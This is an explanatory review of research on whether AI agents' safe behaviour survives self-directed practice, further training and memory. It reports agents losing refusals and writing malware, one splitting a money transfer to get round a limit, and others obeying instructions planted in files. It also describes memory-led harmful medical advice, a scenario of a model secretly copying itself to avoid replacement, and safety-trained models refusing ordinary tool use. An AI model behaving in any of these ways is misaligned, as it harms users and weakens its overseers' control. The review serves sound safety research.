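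So a developer can't assume that a language model will seek out what it has yet to learn. If a model that behaved like GPT-5 in this game chose its own exercises, it would probably repeat easy ones it had already mastered. That would waste training time but would hardly expose it to anything unfamiliar. The worry about learning-progress curiosity therefore applies mainly to systems where someone has built in a rule for choosing tasks or trained a proposer. Gemini's results are a reason not to assume this will stay true, and Molinaro and colleagues warn that newer models may behave differently.

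### Robots and language models

The robots that practised by learning progress did no serious damage, but several of the reasons for this don't apply to language models.

| | Robots | Language models |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the task space | Small, with limits set by the designers | As large as the set of problems that a model can write and a program can check |
| How the system measures progress | Change in errors or competence over time | Usually the current success rate |
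| What limits harm | A weak or fixed body and few objects within reach | Lists of forbidden software, checks on each task, and limits on the tools available |
| Learned safe behaviour to lose | None | Refusals and caution, if the model has had safety training |
| Effect of practice on other tasks | Mostly on similar actions, or through access to new objects | Potentially on anything the model does |

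Developers partly choose how large the task space is. Absolute Zero's tasks are puzzles about short programs, and solving one changes nothing outside the computer that runs it. Its reach is limited, like that of a robot arm bolted in front of two joysticks. If a developer gave the same loop a command line and let the proposer write tasks about real files and accounts, solving a task could change those files and accounts.

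Progress can be measured properly in language models too. MAGELLAN did so with a small one, and the main obstacle for larger models is cost. Until progress is measured in larger models, they may keep practising tasks that a robot would have abandoned. This matters most if failed attempts do damage, since a success rate that stays at 20 per cent means four failures for every success.

Absolute Zero's list of forbidden packages excludes only what somebody decided to put on it, whereas a robot's body limits the robot even if nobody has thought about what it might do elsewhere. The list is meant to protect the Python environment from damage, not to teach the model caution.

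The robots also had no safety training that practice could undo. The same is largely true of the models in many self-play experiments, which developers have not yet trained to follow instructions or refuse requests. Good results from those experiments, or the occasional alarming reasoning that Zhao and colleagues report, are therefore little evidence of whether self-chosen practice would make a safety-trained model less safe.

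Such wear is possible because a language model's abilities share the same weights, whereas the robot dog's practice at biting hardly changed its predictions about turning its head. Absolute Zero's 7-billion-parameter coding model practised only on small programs it wrote itself, and its mathematics average rose by 15 points. Other coding models, trained on expert-chosen tasks, gained less than one point on average. Nothing in the list of practised tasks indicated so large a gain in another subject, and a developer reading such a list could just as easily miss a change in how the model responds to a dangerous request.

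## Tests of whether safe behaviour carries over to unfamiliar tasks

Researchers have mostly found that safe behaviour carries over to unfamiliar tasks less well than ability does, but the size of the gap depends on what makes the task unfamiliar. If safety training protected a model on tasks it never included, much as practice on small programs may improve a model's mathematics, it would hardly matter that the training covered few tasks. Researchers have tested this by training models to act safely on some tasks and testing them on others, and by comparing what models say in conversation with what they do when they have tools.

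### Measuring coverage

To find the thinly covered tasks, a developer could count the safety-training examples or safety tests for each kind of task, or measure how far a new task is from those already covered, but each of these measures has a problem.

Counting examples gives a one-line refusal the same weight as a forty-step session in which an agent asks before overwriting a file. The count also depends on how the developer sorts the tasks. Some safety training targets agents, but *Beyond Task Completion* (2026) points out that it deals mainly with structured tools, where the tool's name and settings show what an action will do. An agent that operates a computer by mouse lacks this information, since a click in the same place might save a file or delete it.

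A count of safety tests can overstate how thoroughly they cover a risk. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2026) catalogues 40 sets of tests and sorts them by ten kinds of risk. Six deal specifically with an agent's memory, and all six test attacks, such as planting false records. None focuses on cases where the agent's own software drops a safety instruction while condensing its memory, as happened to the OpenClaw agent that began deleting emails.

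The tests also rank models differently for safety. When Li and colleagues ran 12 models on four sets of tests, the rankings had an agreement score of 0.10, on a scale where 1 means identical rankings. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) compared 18 models on three sets. Llama-3.1-8B came first at not completing harmful tasks, but when judging records of other agents' work, it labelled 96 per cent of the harmless ones unsafe. Wang and colleagues object to using one score as a substitute for another. They don't conclude that any of the tests is invalid, because each measures a different behaviour.

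One of these scores is flawed for an agent that is still learning, because it depends on how much of a harmful task the agent completes. An agent that tries to do harm and fails still scores as fairly safe. Li and colleagues mention a similar problem with web agents. The team behind one set of tests called these agents' protection against attacks "security by incompetence", and it disappears as the agents improve.

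Distance from familiar tasks seems the most natural measure of how unfamiliar a task is, but someone has to define that distance. *RACC* (Wei, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses the model's hidden states, the numbers it computes internally while reading a prompt. The method finds the main directions in which these states vary across known harmful prompts, then measures how fully a set of tests covers those directions. By design, near-copies of a test add little coverage, and harmless prompts should add none. This makes sense for testing whether a model refuses harmful requests. But a request to migrate a database is harmless, so it would add no coverage even if the agent might destroy a backup while carrying it out.

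Two tasks can be close together and still need quite different precautions, so even a good measure of the distance between them would not show how much the safe action changes from one to the other.

### Why safe behaviour can be harder to generalise

In *Why Does Agentic Safety Fail to Generalize Across Tasks?*, Slutzky, Slor and colleagues (2026) turn this idea into a theorem and test it. Their agent learns by imitating a teacher on some tasks and then has to perform new ones. They compare a safe teacher with one that does the same tasks but ignores safety. Safety can mean avoiding forbidden states or continuing to do well when something disturbs the agent. They measure how far the agent's actions differ from its teacher's rather than comparing rewards, because acting safely can itself reduce the reward.

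The theorem covers a simple world in which the state and the action are lists of numbers:

next state = A × state + B × action + D × disturbance

A, B and D are fixed matrices. A determines how much of the present state persists, and B how strongly actions affect the next state. The agent loses reward when it acts and when the state moves away from zero. The matrix Q sets how heavily each departure from zero counts, and choosing a task means choosing Q. The matrix R sets the penalty for acting and stays the same.

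For each Q, control theory gives a best controller, a matrix K that turns the current state into an action. The ordinary controller, K_unsafe(Q), gets the highest average reward under random disturbances. The safe controller, K_safe(Q), performs best under the worst disturbances of a limited total size. An agent that handles new tasks well has in effect learned the whole mapping from Q to K.

The difficulty of learning this mapping depends partly on its Lipschitz constant, the largest change in K for a given change in Q. If the constant is low, similar tasks need similar controllers, so the agent can rely on what worked before. If it is high, a small change in the task may require a very different controller. Slutzky and colleagues prove that

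Lip(K_safe) ≥ c × Lip(K_unsafe), where c = α³ / [‖A‖ (2 + 4‖B‖²‖R⁻¹‖)]

The double bars denote the size of a matrix. The factor α lies between 0 and 1 and is high when the state persists most in the direction where actions have the strongest effect and take the least effort.

In one of the paper's experiments, ‖B‖ is 0.5, ‖R⁻¹‖ is 1 and α is 0.9, so c is 0.243/‖A‖. If ‖A‖ is 0.05, the safe mapping's constant is at least 4.9 times the ordinary one's. If ‖A‖ is 0.35, c is only 0.69, and the theorem doesn't establish that the safe mapping is harder. When little of the state persists, departures from zero die out by themselves, so the ordinary controller has little to do on any task and hardly changes between tasks. The proof's lower limit for the safe controller doesn't shrink in the same way, which is why c is larger when ‖A‖ is small.

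The theorem needs three assumptions:

- The state must die out fast enough without any control. With the values above, ‖A‖ has to be below about 0.36.
- A, B and D must be symmetric, and the order in which they and R are multiplied must not matter. This splits the problem into separate one-dimensional problems that have exact solutions.
- In at least one of the directions that determine α, the state must persist to some extent and disturbances must have some effect.

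The result doesn't seem to depend on these strong restrictions. The researchers estimated both constants in 90 random systems not built to meet them, and the safe mapping's constant was consistently larger. The theorem also assumes that the agent has learned its training tasks perfectly, so further practice on those tasks wouldn't remove the problem. The theorem's weak point is that the Lipschitz constant is only a proxy for how hard a mapping is to learn, since a mapping might change sharply in one small region and be easy to learn everywhere else.

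### Experiments with safe and ordinary teachers

Slutzky and colleagues therefore trained agents and measured their errors directly. For the controllers and the quadcopter, the table gives the error as the squared difference between their output and the teacher's, as a percentage of the squared size of the teacher's output. For the language model, it gives the percentage of steps on which the model's action differed from the teacher's.

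| Experiment | Teacher | Error on trained tasks | Error on new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Controller, learned directly | Safe | 0.01% | 12.7% |
| | Ordinary | 0.13% | 0.14% |
| Controller, learned from sample actions | Safe | 0.02% | 40.2% |
| | Ordinary | 0.01% | 0.3% |
| Simulated quadcopter | Safe, avoiding forbidden zones | 0.006% | 1.4% |
| | Safe, resisting disturbances | 0.007% | 1.9% |
| | Ordinary | 0.003% | 0.2% |
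| Language model, customer records | Safe | 16.5% | 25.9% |
| | Ordinary | 15.8% | 16.9% |

The first controller experiment is the clearest test. A neural network was given 64,000 tasks with their exact controllers and then had to produce controllers for 16,000 new tasks. It did about as well on new tasks as on old ones with the ordinary controllers, but with the safe controllers its error was about a thousand times as large on new tasks as on old ones.

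In the quadcopter experiment, each task was to fly to a different target. One safe teacher steered around 25 forbidden cubes, and another had trained against an opponent that pushed the craft with up to a fifth of its weight in force. The students practised on 30 targets and were then tested on ten new ones. The errors measure how badly the students imitated their teachers, but not how often they entered a forbidden cube.

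In the language-model experiment, the teacher was GPT-5.2, which created and updated customer records either with or without a list of safety rules. One rule was to notify the user before saving personal data, and another was to warn them before entering a phone number that didn't have ten digits. The student, a small Llama model with about a billion parameters, trained on 24 kinds of task and was then tested on six new ones. It never saw the rules and had to infer them from the teacher's behaviour.

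About 12 per cent of the safe teacher's steps were extra ones, presumably mostly notices and warnings. If its student did as well on the other steps as the ordinary teacher's student did, then by a rough calculation it got about a fifth of the extra steps wrong on familiar tasks and about nine tenths wrong on new ones. The scoring may exaggerate the failure, because an action had to match the teacher's exactly, so a sensible warning in different words counted as an error. The student could also reuse familiar wording more easily on familiar tasks.

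Slutzky and colleagues' explanation isn't really specific to safety. A teacher that flew elaborate loops would also be harder to imitate on new routes. Safe behaviour is hard to transfer in these experiments because it adds conditions that depend on the details of each task. A blunt rule, such as never deleting anything, is the same for every task and should carry over easily, though it would make an agent much less useful.

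A learner that chooses its own tasks may become able to do a new task before it learns the precautions that task requires. Suppose a coding agent can migrate one brand of database, and its developers have taught it which backups to leave alone in that system. Its skill carries over to a second brand, and its success rate on those migrations rises from 10 to 40 per cent with little practice. Because the rate is rising, a learning-progress rule assigns more of these migrations, even though the success rate doesn't show whether the agent knows which backups matter in the new system.

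Slutzky and colleagues conclude that more safety training on a limited set of tasks may not be enough. However, they studied only imitation. An agent that practises by trial and reward could learn the precautions on the new task itself, provided the reward penalises the damage.

### From conversation to action

A task can also be unfamiliar because the model has to act instead of talk. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young (2026), in *Questionnaire Responses Do Not Capture the Safety of AI Agents*, argue that this difference undermines both safety tests and safety training. The leading training methods mostly compare two written answers to one short prompt, whereas an agent reads a long stream of mixed material and takes a series of actions, each of which can change what it sees next. The software around the agent, often called a scaffold, also adds planning and memory.

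They illustrate the difference with a model that is about to be replaced. In a typical test, the model is told about the situation and that it could secretly copy itself, then asked whether it would. A deployed agent might learn of its replacement from one cheerful email among messages about lunch plans, a fire-safety policy and office gossip, and nobody would point out that it had a decision to make.

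In 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported an experiment on a misaligned model, one whose behaviour departed from what its developers wanted. According to Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young, they trained it only on conversation, using standard reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people's preferences between answers determine the reward. The model then behaved well in chat tests but not in agentic tasks, so a developer who had run only the chat tests would have thought the problem was solved.

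This is probably the most worrying result for the third link in the chain, thin coverage, because the safety training did work on tasks that resembled it. But the model was misaligned to begin with, so the experiment shows that chat training can leave misalignment in place, not that ordinary models are misaligned. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young call the evidence in this area preliminary and say the general size of the gap is unknown.

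To isolate the effect of tools, Yu, Carroll and Bentley (2026), in *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents*, gave two models the same requests to transfer money, with and without a transfer tool. The rules allowed at most $1,000 per transfer and forbade splitting a larger sum. Without the tool, Llama 3.1 always followed the rules, and Mistral 7B broke them in no more than 18 per cent of answers to any type of request. The table shows how often each model broke the rules, or tried to, with the tool.

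| How the request was presented | Llama 3.1 70B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Plainly | 63% | 0% |
| As an internal adjustment | 85% | 76% |
| With arithmetic to do first | 82% | 57% |
| With a claim of special authority | 44% | 26% |
| As an emergency | 12% | 18% |

In one example, the model was asked to move $2,000 as an internal correction. It refused and cited the limit when it didn't have the tool, but sent $1,000 twice when it did.

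Both models are now old, and the experiment used only one kind of task. A chatbot that cannot move money also loses nothing by declining. The differences between the rows are more informative than the overall rates. Claims of authority and emergencies, which are familiar tricks for getting a model to break its rules, led to fewer violations than requests that sounded like routine bookkeeping. Perhaps the models had learned to recognise suspicious requests more than to check what their own actions would do.

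An agent's safety can also depend on the framework it runs in. Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *ClawSafety*, hid malicious instructions in the files, emails and web pages that an agent reads. Claude Sonnet 4.6 carried out the harmful action in 40.0 per cent of cases in one framework and 48.6 per cent in another. A developer could therefore cover a kind of task well in one framework but know less about how safely the same model does that task in another.

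### The cold-start effect

One recent result seems to suggest the opposite. Sun, Liu and Weng (2026), in *The Cold-Start Safety Gap in LLM Agents*, found that agents became safer after completing a few ordinary tasks. They wrote 400 harmful requests, involving harms such as fraud and privacy violations, for agents with tools such as a bank account or a file system. Before each request, the agent completed zero to 20 harmless tasks with the same tools.

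All seven models were least safe when the harmful request came at the start of a conversation. Llama-3.1-8B acted safely on 6 per cent of harmful requests at the start, 39 per cent after one ordinary task, and 58 per cent after 20. The safety rate of the safest model, a version of Gemma 4, rose from 83 to 92 per cent. On two existing sets of safety tests, 20 ordinary tasks raised the average safety rate by 23 and 8 percentage points.

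The researchers then changed parts of the earlier conversation to see what caused the improvement. The requests for ordinary work mattered more than the agent's replies. When they replaced every reply with a short, agreeable sentence, Llama-3.3-70B improved more than it did after real work, from 25 to 86 per cent. These false replies also made several models much worse at using tools, which would also limit the harm they could do. Completing real tasks left tool use almost unchanged, so worse tool use can't explain the main result. Sun and colleagues suggest that a run of ordinary jobs brings out the model's "agent persona", which includes some caution.

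The models' weights never changed, so these results do not show that practising ordinary tasks makes agents safer. The earlier tasks were only text included in the model's input for each reply, and starting a new conversation would remove their effect. Such text influences which of a model's existing tendencies show up, whereas training changes the tendencies themselves, and that change persists into every later conversation, including one that opens with a harmful request.

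Training also rewards an agent for passing automatic checks. If the agent deletes a backup to finish a job and the check passes, the update makes it more likely to do so again. The same deletion during a conversation has no such effect. Twenty ordinary tasks in a conversation are therefore a poor guide to the effect of 20,000 in training, which researchers have to measure separately.

In the same study, Sun and colleagues did change a model's weights, by training Qwen3-4B on 18,749 examples that mixed refusals of harmful requests with ordinary tool use. The model became much safer on all three sets of safety tests, but its accuracy on a test of multi-step tool use fell from 64 to 17 per cent because it had largely stopped calling its tools. Its caution carried over to new tasks without the ability to tell a harmful action from a useful one.

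The cold-start result applies most directly to a deployed agent with fixed weights and a growing memory. If its notes record ordinary jobs, it may start each session already warmed up. Twenty tasks is a short history, though, and a much longer one may have a different effect. Li and colleagues cite research in which refusal rates shifted by 30 to 70 per cent once the model's input passed 100,000 tokens (word fragments).

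### Which unfamiliar tasks are risky

Safety seems more likely to fail when a request looks routine and the harm comes from how the agent carries it out than when the subject is new. The split transfers and the missing warnings in the customer records both fit this description. By contrast, a safety-trained model that has never discussed beekeeping will probably still refuse to help poison a neighbour's hives, because the harm is clear from the request itself.

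*AgentBoundary* (2026) tested whether agents could both complete authorised work and block hidden harm, using 2,787 groups of related tasks. No agent was consistently good at both. Adding a component that corrects the agent's reasoning improved completion in all ten configurations tested, and in eight of them it did not weaken protection against hidden harm, so the weakness is at least partly fixable.

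Fast learning progress shows that an agent is still learning to do a task, but not that the task's dangers are unfamiliar to it. An agent that improves quickly at geometry problems, or at puzzles like those in Absolute Zero, gains few new ways to cause damage.

The overlap is much greater when the pool contains real work with tools. Tasks with automatic checks often require the agent to act, and chat-based safety training carries over poorly to action. As its success rate rises, the agent also becomes able to do harm that it previously lacked the skill to do. For example, an agent that can't get into the backup server can't delete the backups, so a test at that stage might record it as safe. When it first starts to succeed, it can do damage but has had little chance to learn the precautions, and this is also when a learning-progress rule gives the task more practice.

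Nobody appears to have measured learning progress and safe behaviour on the same set of tasks, which would be needed to tell whether progress and coverage are positively or negatively correlated. Researchers could save copies of a safety-trained agent during ordinary reinforcement learning, record its success rate on each kind of task, and count how often its successful runs broke something. If the breakages were concentrated where success was rising fastest, the learning-progress rule would steer practice towards the tasks the agent does least safely.

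## Safety measured before and after further training

Three teams have tested models' safety before and after further training, and their results seem to conflict. One found that models became less safe after training on tasks that they or a companion model had generated. Another found that reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards left safety roughly unchanged, and a third found that most of the effect of an agent's safety training remained after later training for helpfulness.

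### Models trained on generated tasks

Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, looked for harmful side effects in agents that improve themselves. They tested four kinds of self-improvement, in which the agent changes its weights, memory, tools or workflow (the sequence of steps its software follows on each task).

To test the effect of changes to the weights, the study compared the published models from three systems with the models they had started from. In Absolute Zero, one model writes short programming puzzles and solves them. AgentGen generates varied simulated environments, writes planning tasks for them, and trains a Llama model with 70 billion parameters on action sequences from those tasks. SEAgent learns to operate a computer by mouse and keyboard, using tasks that a separate "curriculum generator" makes harder as the agent improves.

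Absolute Zero tested its models on three sets of harmful conversational requests: HarmBench (400 requests), HEx-PHI (300) and SALAD-Bench (about 21,000). It also tested the coding models on RedCode-Gen, which has 160 requests for malicious software. The table gives the percentage of safe answers (refusals, for RedCode-Gen) before and after training.

| Starting model | HarmBench | HEx-PHI | SALAD-Bench | RedCode-Gen |
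|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 64.0 → 59.5 | 59.0 → 56.3 | 75.4 → 69.2 | – |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 64.8 → 57.0 | 70.3 → 58.7 | 78.2 → 70.8 | – |
| Qwen2.5 Coder 7B | 70.5 → 63.5 | 70.0 → 59.3 | 82.1 → 72.7 | 31.3 → 0.6 |
| Qwen2.5 Coder 14B | 66.5 → 60.8 | 55.3 → 45.0 | 73.4 → 67.7 | 32.5 → 5.0 |

A fall of 4.5 points on only 400 requests could be due to chance. But every score in the table fell, and SALAD-Bench is large enough that chance can't explain drops of six to nine points.

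Shao and colleagues also reran Absolute Zero's training on the two smaller models for 200 steps and tested them on HarmBench every ten steps. Safety declined gradually rather than collapsing at any single step. This is relatively good news for developers, because regular tests could catch such a decline early.

The loss on RedCode-Gen is much larger than the others. The test consists of requests for Python functions, which the models had spent their whole training reading and writing. So the models lost most of their caution on the test that most resembled their practice, even though the researchers examined the puzzles and solutions and found nothing unsafe in them.

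The other two systems also became less safe. AgentGen's score fell on Agent-SafetyBench, a set of 2,000 tasks for agents with tools. On 140 risky computer tasks, the share SEAgent completed unsafely rose from 39.5 to 55.3 per cent. This share rose from 18 to 71 per cent on tasks with phishing websites and fell from 44 to 13 per cent on tasks with "prove you are human" checks, but each kind had only about 14 tasks.

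Part of SEAgent's rise may reflect greater skill. Its average success rate in five ordinary programs went from 11 to 35 per cent, and an agent that is better at using a computer will also finish more harmful tasks. But greater skill doesn't explain why, after training, the agent carried out some harmful instructions that it had previously refused outright. In one case it began inserting a horrific picture into a normal video to frighten viewers.

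To remedy this, Shao and colleagues briefly trained one Absolute Zero model for safety using direct preference optimisation (DPO), which teaches a model to favour the better of two recorded answers. Training on 1,000 pairs of answers raised its HarmBench score from 59.5 to 62.75 per cent, recovering nearly three quarters of the loss. They did not try this on the coding models, which had lost far more on RedCode-Gen.

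### The missing comparison

Absolute Zero's four starting models were base models, which have had little or no training in refusing requests. Some of their answers may have been rated safe only because they were vague or very short, since HarmBench's judge doesn't count such answers as harmful. A model that learned to give fuller answers would then look less safe without having become less cautious. This can't explain the RedCode-Gen results, where only a clear refusal counted as safe, and it doesn't apply to AgentGen, which started from a model that already had safety training.

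None of the three systems chose tasks by learning progress. Absolute Zero chose them by current success rate, SEAgent by its recent failures, and AgentGen for variety. Safety fell in all three, so the cause may be something they share, such as long training that doesn't account for safety. If so, safety would also fall if a developer picked every task by hand, and learning-progress curiosity would not make the drop worse.

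Nobody knows how much the choice of tasks affects safety. To measure this, researchers would have to train a second copy of each model by the same method and for equally long on randomly chosen tasks, and Shao and colleagues had no such copy. They instead changed the training method and kept the tasks roughly constant. They collected the correct solutions from an Absolute Zero run and trained the smaller coding model to imitate them. Its HarmBench score fell from 70.5 to 52.25 per cent, whereas reinforcement learning lowered it to 63.5 per cent, a difference of about 11 points between the two methods.

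Zhao and colleagues, who built Absolute Zero, also trained a version in which they prompted the proposer but did not train it. Average accuracy dropped slightly, from 46.8 to 45.4 per cent. They reported no safety scores for this version, which could have helped show whether the proposer's reward made the full system less safe. If safety fell as far without that reward, the reward could hardly be the cause.

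Zhao and colleagues did report some worrying reasoning from a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, which they call an "uh-oh moment". At step 132 of its training, the model planned a ludicrously convoluted function and wrote that the aim was to "outsmart all these groups of intelligent machines and less intelligent humans". This is less sinister in context, because the proposer is instructed to write a puzzle hard enough to serve as an IQ test, which more or less means outsmarting the solver. Zhao and colleagues saw several such cases but don't say how often they occurred, or whether the original Llama model would have written the same thing. They conclude that such systems still need oversight, which seems right, but the example is weak evidence that training made the model less safe.

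### Memory with fixed weights

An agent can also become less safe without any change to its weights. SE-Agent, a coding agent unrelated to the similarly named SEAgent, stores lessons from earlier jobs. Shao and colleagues ran it through 50 software problems three times, using a Qwen3 coding model with 480 billion parameters. They then gave the model the stored lessons together with the RedCode-Gen requests. It refused 54.4 per cent of the requests, compared with 99.4 per cent without the lessons, and the rate of successful attacks rose from 0.6 to 20.6 per cent. The lessons also raised the share of software problems the agent solved from 46 to 60 per cent.

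It is hard to say how much of this came from the lessons themselves, because the instructions also changed. In the first test they said only that the model was a helpful coding assistant, while in the second they also told it to use its strategies and memories to complete the current task. The researchers didn't test that added instruction with an empty or irrelevant memory. The wording clearly mattered, because refusals rose to 66.9 per cent when the model was told that memories were only for reference and that it must decide independently. This change didn't reduce the agent's ability, as it still solved 60 per cent of the software problems.

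Sun and colleagues, by contrast, found that agents became safer after a few ordinary tasks in the same conversation. The two results may be compatible, since Sun and colleagues' agents had room to improve, while the Qwen3 model already refused nearly everything. Their agents also had only a plain record of earlier tasks, with no instruction to apply lessons from it.

Memory can do more damage if it records which actions earned good ratings. Shao and colleagues wrote 40 test cases in sales, customer service, medicine and finance, each with a short history of ratings. No model acted unsafely without the history, but with it GPT-5 acted unsafely in 14 cases and Gemini 2.5 Pro in 39. In one case, a user reported being shot in the chest. According to the history, patients had given terrible ratings after emergency visits that turned out to be unnecessary, so Gemini recommended rest and deep breathing.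 Telling the models to treat memories as references cut the average rate of unsafe responses from 71.8 to 51.4 per cent.

The researchers wrote these histories to make the wrong action look successful, so the rates don't show how often an agent's own history would mislead it. In a separate simulation, a customer service agent built up its own record over 100 rounds. It behaved steadily until it granted one unreasonable refund and received a high rating. By round 60 its safety had collapsed, because it had learned to associate refunds with good ratings. A developer who tested this agent every few weeks might see no warning before the change.

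The last two routes, workflow and tools, also led to safety problems. In one experiment, a program called AFlow tested different workflows for writing code and kept the one that performed best. The refusal rate on RedCode-Gen fell from 36.3 to 5.6 per cent. The winning workflow produced three answers and tended to select the most complete piece of malicious software. Adding a reminder to avoid harmful solutions raised the refusal rate only to 13.1 per cent.

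In another experiment, an agent wrote a tool that makes two folders identical, then reused it when a user wanted to update a single settings file. On a real system, the tool would have deleted every other file in the live settings folder, the same kind of accident as deleting a backup during a database migration.

### Training on mathematics and code

The best-known contrary result is in *Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff* (Cho, Song and colleagues, 2025). They compared six models before and after reinforcement learning on mathematics or coding problems, and two models before and after training to imitate worked solutions. Their five safety benchmarks contain 1,418 prompts in total, on subjects from hate speech to physical danger.

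Harmful answers became 3.2 percentage points less common on average after reinforcement learning and 24.8 points more common after imitation. Harm ratings from a second automatic judge, on a scale of 0 to 4, barely changed after reinforcement learning and rose by 0.83 after imitation.

The average for reinforcement learning combines gains and losses in safety. Two of the six runs started from a Qwen model specialised in mathematics, which gave harmful answers to about 60 per cent of the prompts, and both made it considerably safer. In the other four runs, harmful answers became about 2.4 percentage points more common. Three of these started from models that already followed instructions and refused many requests, and their average rate of harmful answers rose from about 12.9 to 15.3 per cent.

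The largest of the three models had the clearest decline in safety. Its rate of harmful answers rose from 9.9 to 15.7 per cent on the biggest benchmark and changed little on the other four. However, the second judge rated one of the smaller models as safer on all five benchmarks after it trained on code. "Roughly maintained" is therefore a fair description for models that were somewhat cautious before the training, but the claim of improvement depends mostly on a model that had shown very little caution.

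Reinforcement learning still reduced safety much less than imitation did. Both imitation runs started from the same largest model and raised its rate on the biggest benchmark to 27.5 and 50.3 per cent. But they also improved its score in a 2024 mathematics competition far more, from 13.3 per cent to 60.0 and 53.3, compared with 16.7 after reinforcement learning. The reinforcement learning run may have preserved safety partly because it changed the model so little.

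### A theorem about safety drift

Cho and colleagues also offer a theorem to explain why safety might survive training. They assume a model first chooses a path, or general pattern of reasoning, from a finite list and then writes its answer. For a given prompt, path r has a probability g(r) of success and a probability s(r) of being safe. Training rewards success and penalizes moving away from the starting model. The size of the penalty depends on a constant, β.

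The best policy under these rules multiplies the starting probability of each path by

w(r) = exp(g(r)/β)

and then rescales the results so that they add up to 1. Paths that succeed more often become more common, especially if β is small. The change in safety is then

safety drift = Cov(s, w) / E[w]

where the covariance and the average are taken over the starting model's paths. The theorem states this as an upper limit on the size of the drift, but the proof gives the exact amount and its sign. The arithmetic is the same as in the earlier formula for the safety coverage of practised tasks. Safety falls if the more successful paths are less safe, and rises if they are safer. If success and safety are independent, it stays the same.

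Suppose a model uses a careful path and a quick path equally often. The careful path succeeds in 50 per cent of attempts and is safe in 90 per cent, while the quick path succeeds in 60 per cent and is safe in 70 per cent. The model therefore starts out safe in 80 per cent of attempts.

| Penalty constant β | Share of quick path after training | Safety after training |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 52% | 79.5% |
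| 0.1 | 73% | 75.4% |
| 0.001 | Nearly 100% | 70.0% |

Cho and colleagues trained the larger model with a β of 0.001 and the smaller ones with 0.0001. With values this small, the best policy takes the most successful path almost every time, even if its advantage is tiny, so the penalty would do little to limit the drift. They also give a worst-case limit that makes no assumption about the covariance, but in the bottom row of the table that limit is 100 percentage points, which rules out nothing. Stopping training early may have protected safety more than the penalty did, because the models probably never reached the best policy.

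The theorem depends on several assumptions:

- Each path keeps the same chances of success and safety throughout. Training changes how often the model takes a path, but teaches it no new skills or shortcuts.
- Training reaches the best policy.
- The model can change its behaviour on each prompt separately. A mathematics reward is the same for every answer to a request for a bomb recipe, so the theorem predicts no drift on that request.
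- For the result of zero drift, success and safety must be independent. This is plausible for arithmetic but false for tasks on which violations pay.

The third assumption is the biggest problem, because a network answers all prompts with the same weights. After practising harmless puzzles, Absolute Zero's models almost stopped refusing to write malicious software. The theorem for learning-progress exploration has a similar weakness.

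The theorem is more useful for the tasks that an agent practises. It suggests that a developer should check, for each kind of task, whether the agent's more successful attempts are also less safe. A learning-progress rule can't detect this because it uses only success rates.

### Safety training that lasted

*Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents* (Plaut, 2026) studied agents doing ordinary jobs with simulated tools. Another model gave each attempt separate scores from 0 to 3 for safety and helpfulness. In one of the 144 tasks, the agent is asked to increase a patient's dose of a diabetes drug but isn't told the new dose. Before safety training, a small Qwen model guessed a dose and entered it in the patient's record, scoring 1 for safety and 3 for helpfulness. After safety training, it asked for the dose instead and scored 3 for safety and 2 for helpfulness.

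Plaut's four open models already had safety training, but one evaluator scored them only 1.4 to 1.7 for safety at the start because they tended to act before they had the information they needed. Plaut had expected helpfulness training to weaken the effects of the existing safety training. The low starting scores support the third link in the chain, since the developers' safety training had apparently not prepared these models for work with tools.

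So Plaut first trained the models for safety and then for helpfulness, using DPO on pairs of recorded attempts. Half of the tasks served for training and half for testing. The measure of how much safety survived is

persistence = (S_both − S_helpful) / (S_safe − S_helpful)

Here S_both is the safety score after both stages, S_safe the score after safety training alone, and S_helpful the score after helpfulness training alone. A persistence of 1 means that the second stage did not lower the safety score, and 0 means that it erased the gain from the first. Persistence averaged 0.84 and ranged from 0.64 to 1.05 across models. The claim that 84 per cent of the gains survived comes from this average, but those gains are measured against a model trained only for helpfulness, not the original model.

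When the order was reversed, safety training removed nearly all the gains from earlier helpfulness training. Plaut acknowledges that the helpfulness training may have been ineffective, in which case it was never much of a threat to safety.

The covariance argument is a partial explanation. In the recorded attempts, safety and helpfulness were almost uncorrelated, so rewarding helpfulness should have had little effect on safety. By the same reasoning, rewarding safety should have had little effect on helpfulness, but it had a large one. Across all the training runs, models that became safer also became less helpful, and no run produced an agent that was both safe and helpful, even though some of the recorded attempts were both.

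Plaut tested whether safety training lasts when later training uses the same tasks, but not whether it lasts when the agent moves on to different ones. This is the main limitation for an agent that chooses its own tasks.

### Why the results differ

The studies can be set side by side, with changes in percentage points except in the last row.

| Later training | Starting model | Safety test | Result |
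|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning on self-written puzzles | Base models | Harmful requests in conversation | Safe answers down 3 to 12 |
| The same | Base models for coding | Requests for malicious software | Refusals down 28 to 31 |
| Self-improvement on computer tasks | Computer-use agent | Risky computer tasks | Unsafe completions up 16 |
| Reinforcement learning on human-chosen problems | Instruction-trained models | Harmful prompts | Harmful answers up 2 |
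| The same | Mathematics models | Harmful prompts | Harmful answers down 15 |
| Imitation of worked solutions | Instruction-trained model | Harmful prompts | Harmful answers up 25 |
| DPO for helpfulness | Agents with recent safety training | Careful use of tools | 84% of safety gains kept |

The starting model explains some of the disagreement. A model that already answers most harmful prompts has little room to become less safe, and the mathematics models became safer. Two of the studies started from the ordinary Qwen2.5 with 7 billion parameters. Absolute Zero raised its rate of harmful answers on HarmBench from 36.0 to 40.5 per cent. Reinforcement learning on mathematics problems chosen by people raised the rate from about 26.0 to 28.6 per cent on the prompts that Cho and colleagues used. The same automatic judge scored both, and the two trained models improved at mathematics by broadly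 similar amounts.

This is the closest available comparison between self-chosen and human-chosen tasks, and it gives little reason to think the choice of tasks mattered much. Self-chosen tasks did slightly more damage, by two points, but the prompts and the instructions to the model also differed, and either difference could explain the gap.

The training method seems to matter more. In both studies that compared imitation with reinforcement learning, imitation damaged safety more, and one of those studies used the same tasks for both methods. An agent that learns by trial and reward is therefore probably at less risk than one that learns by copying recorded solutions, including its own.

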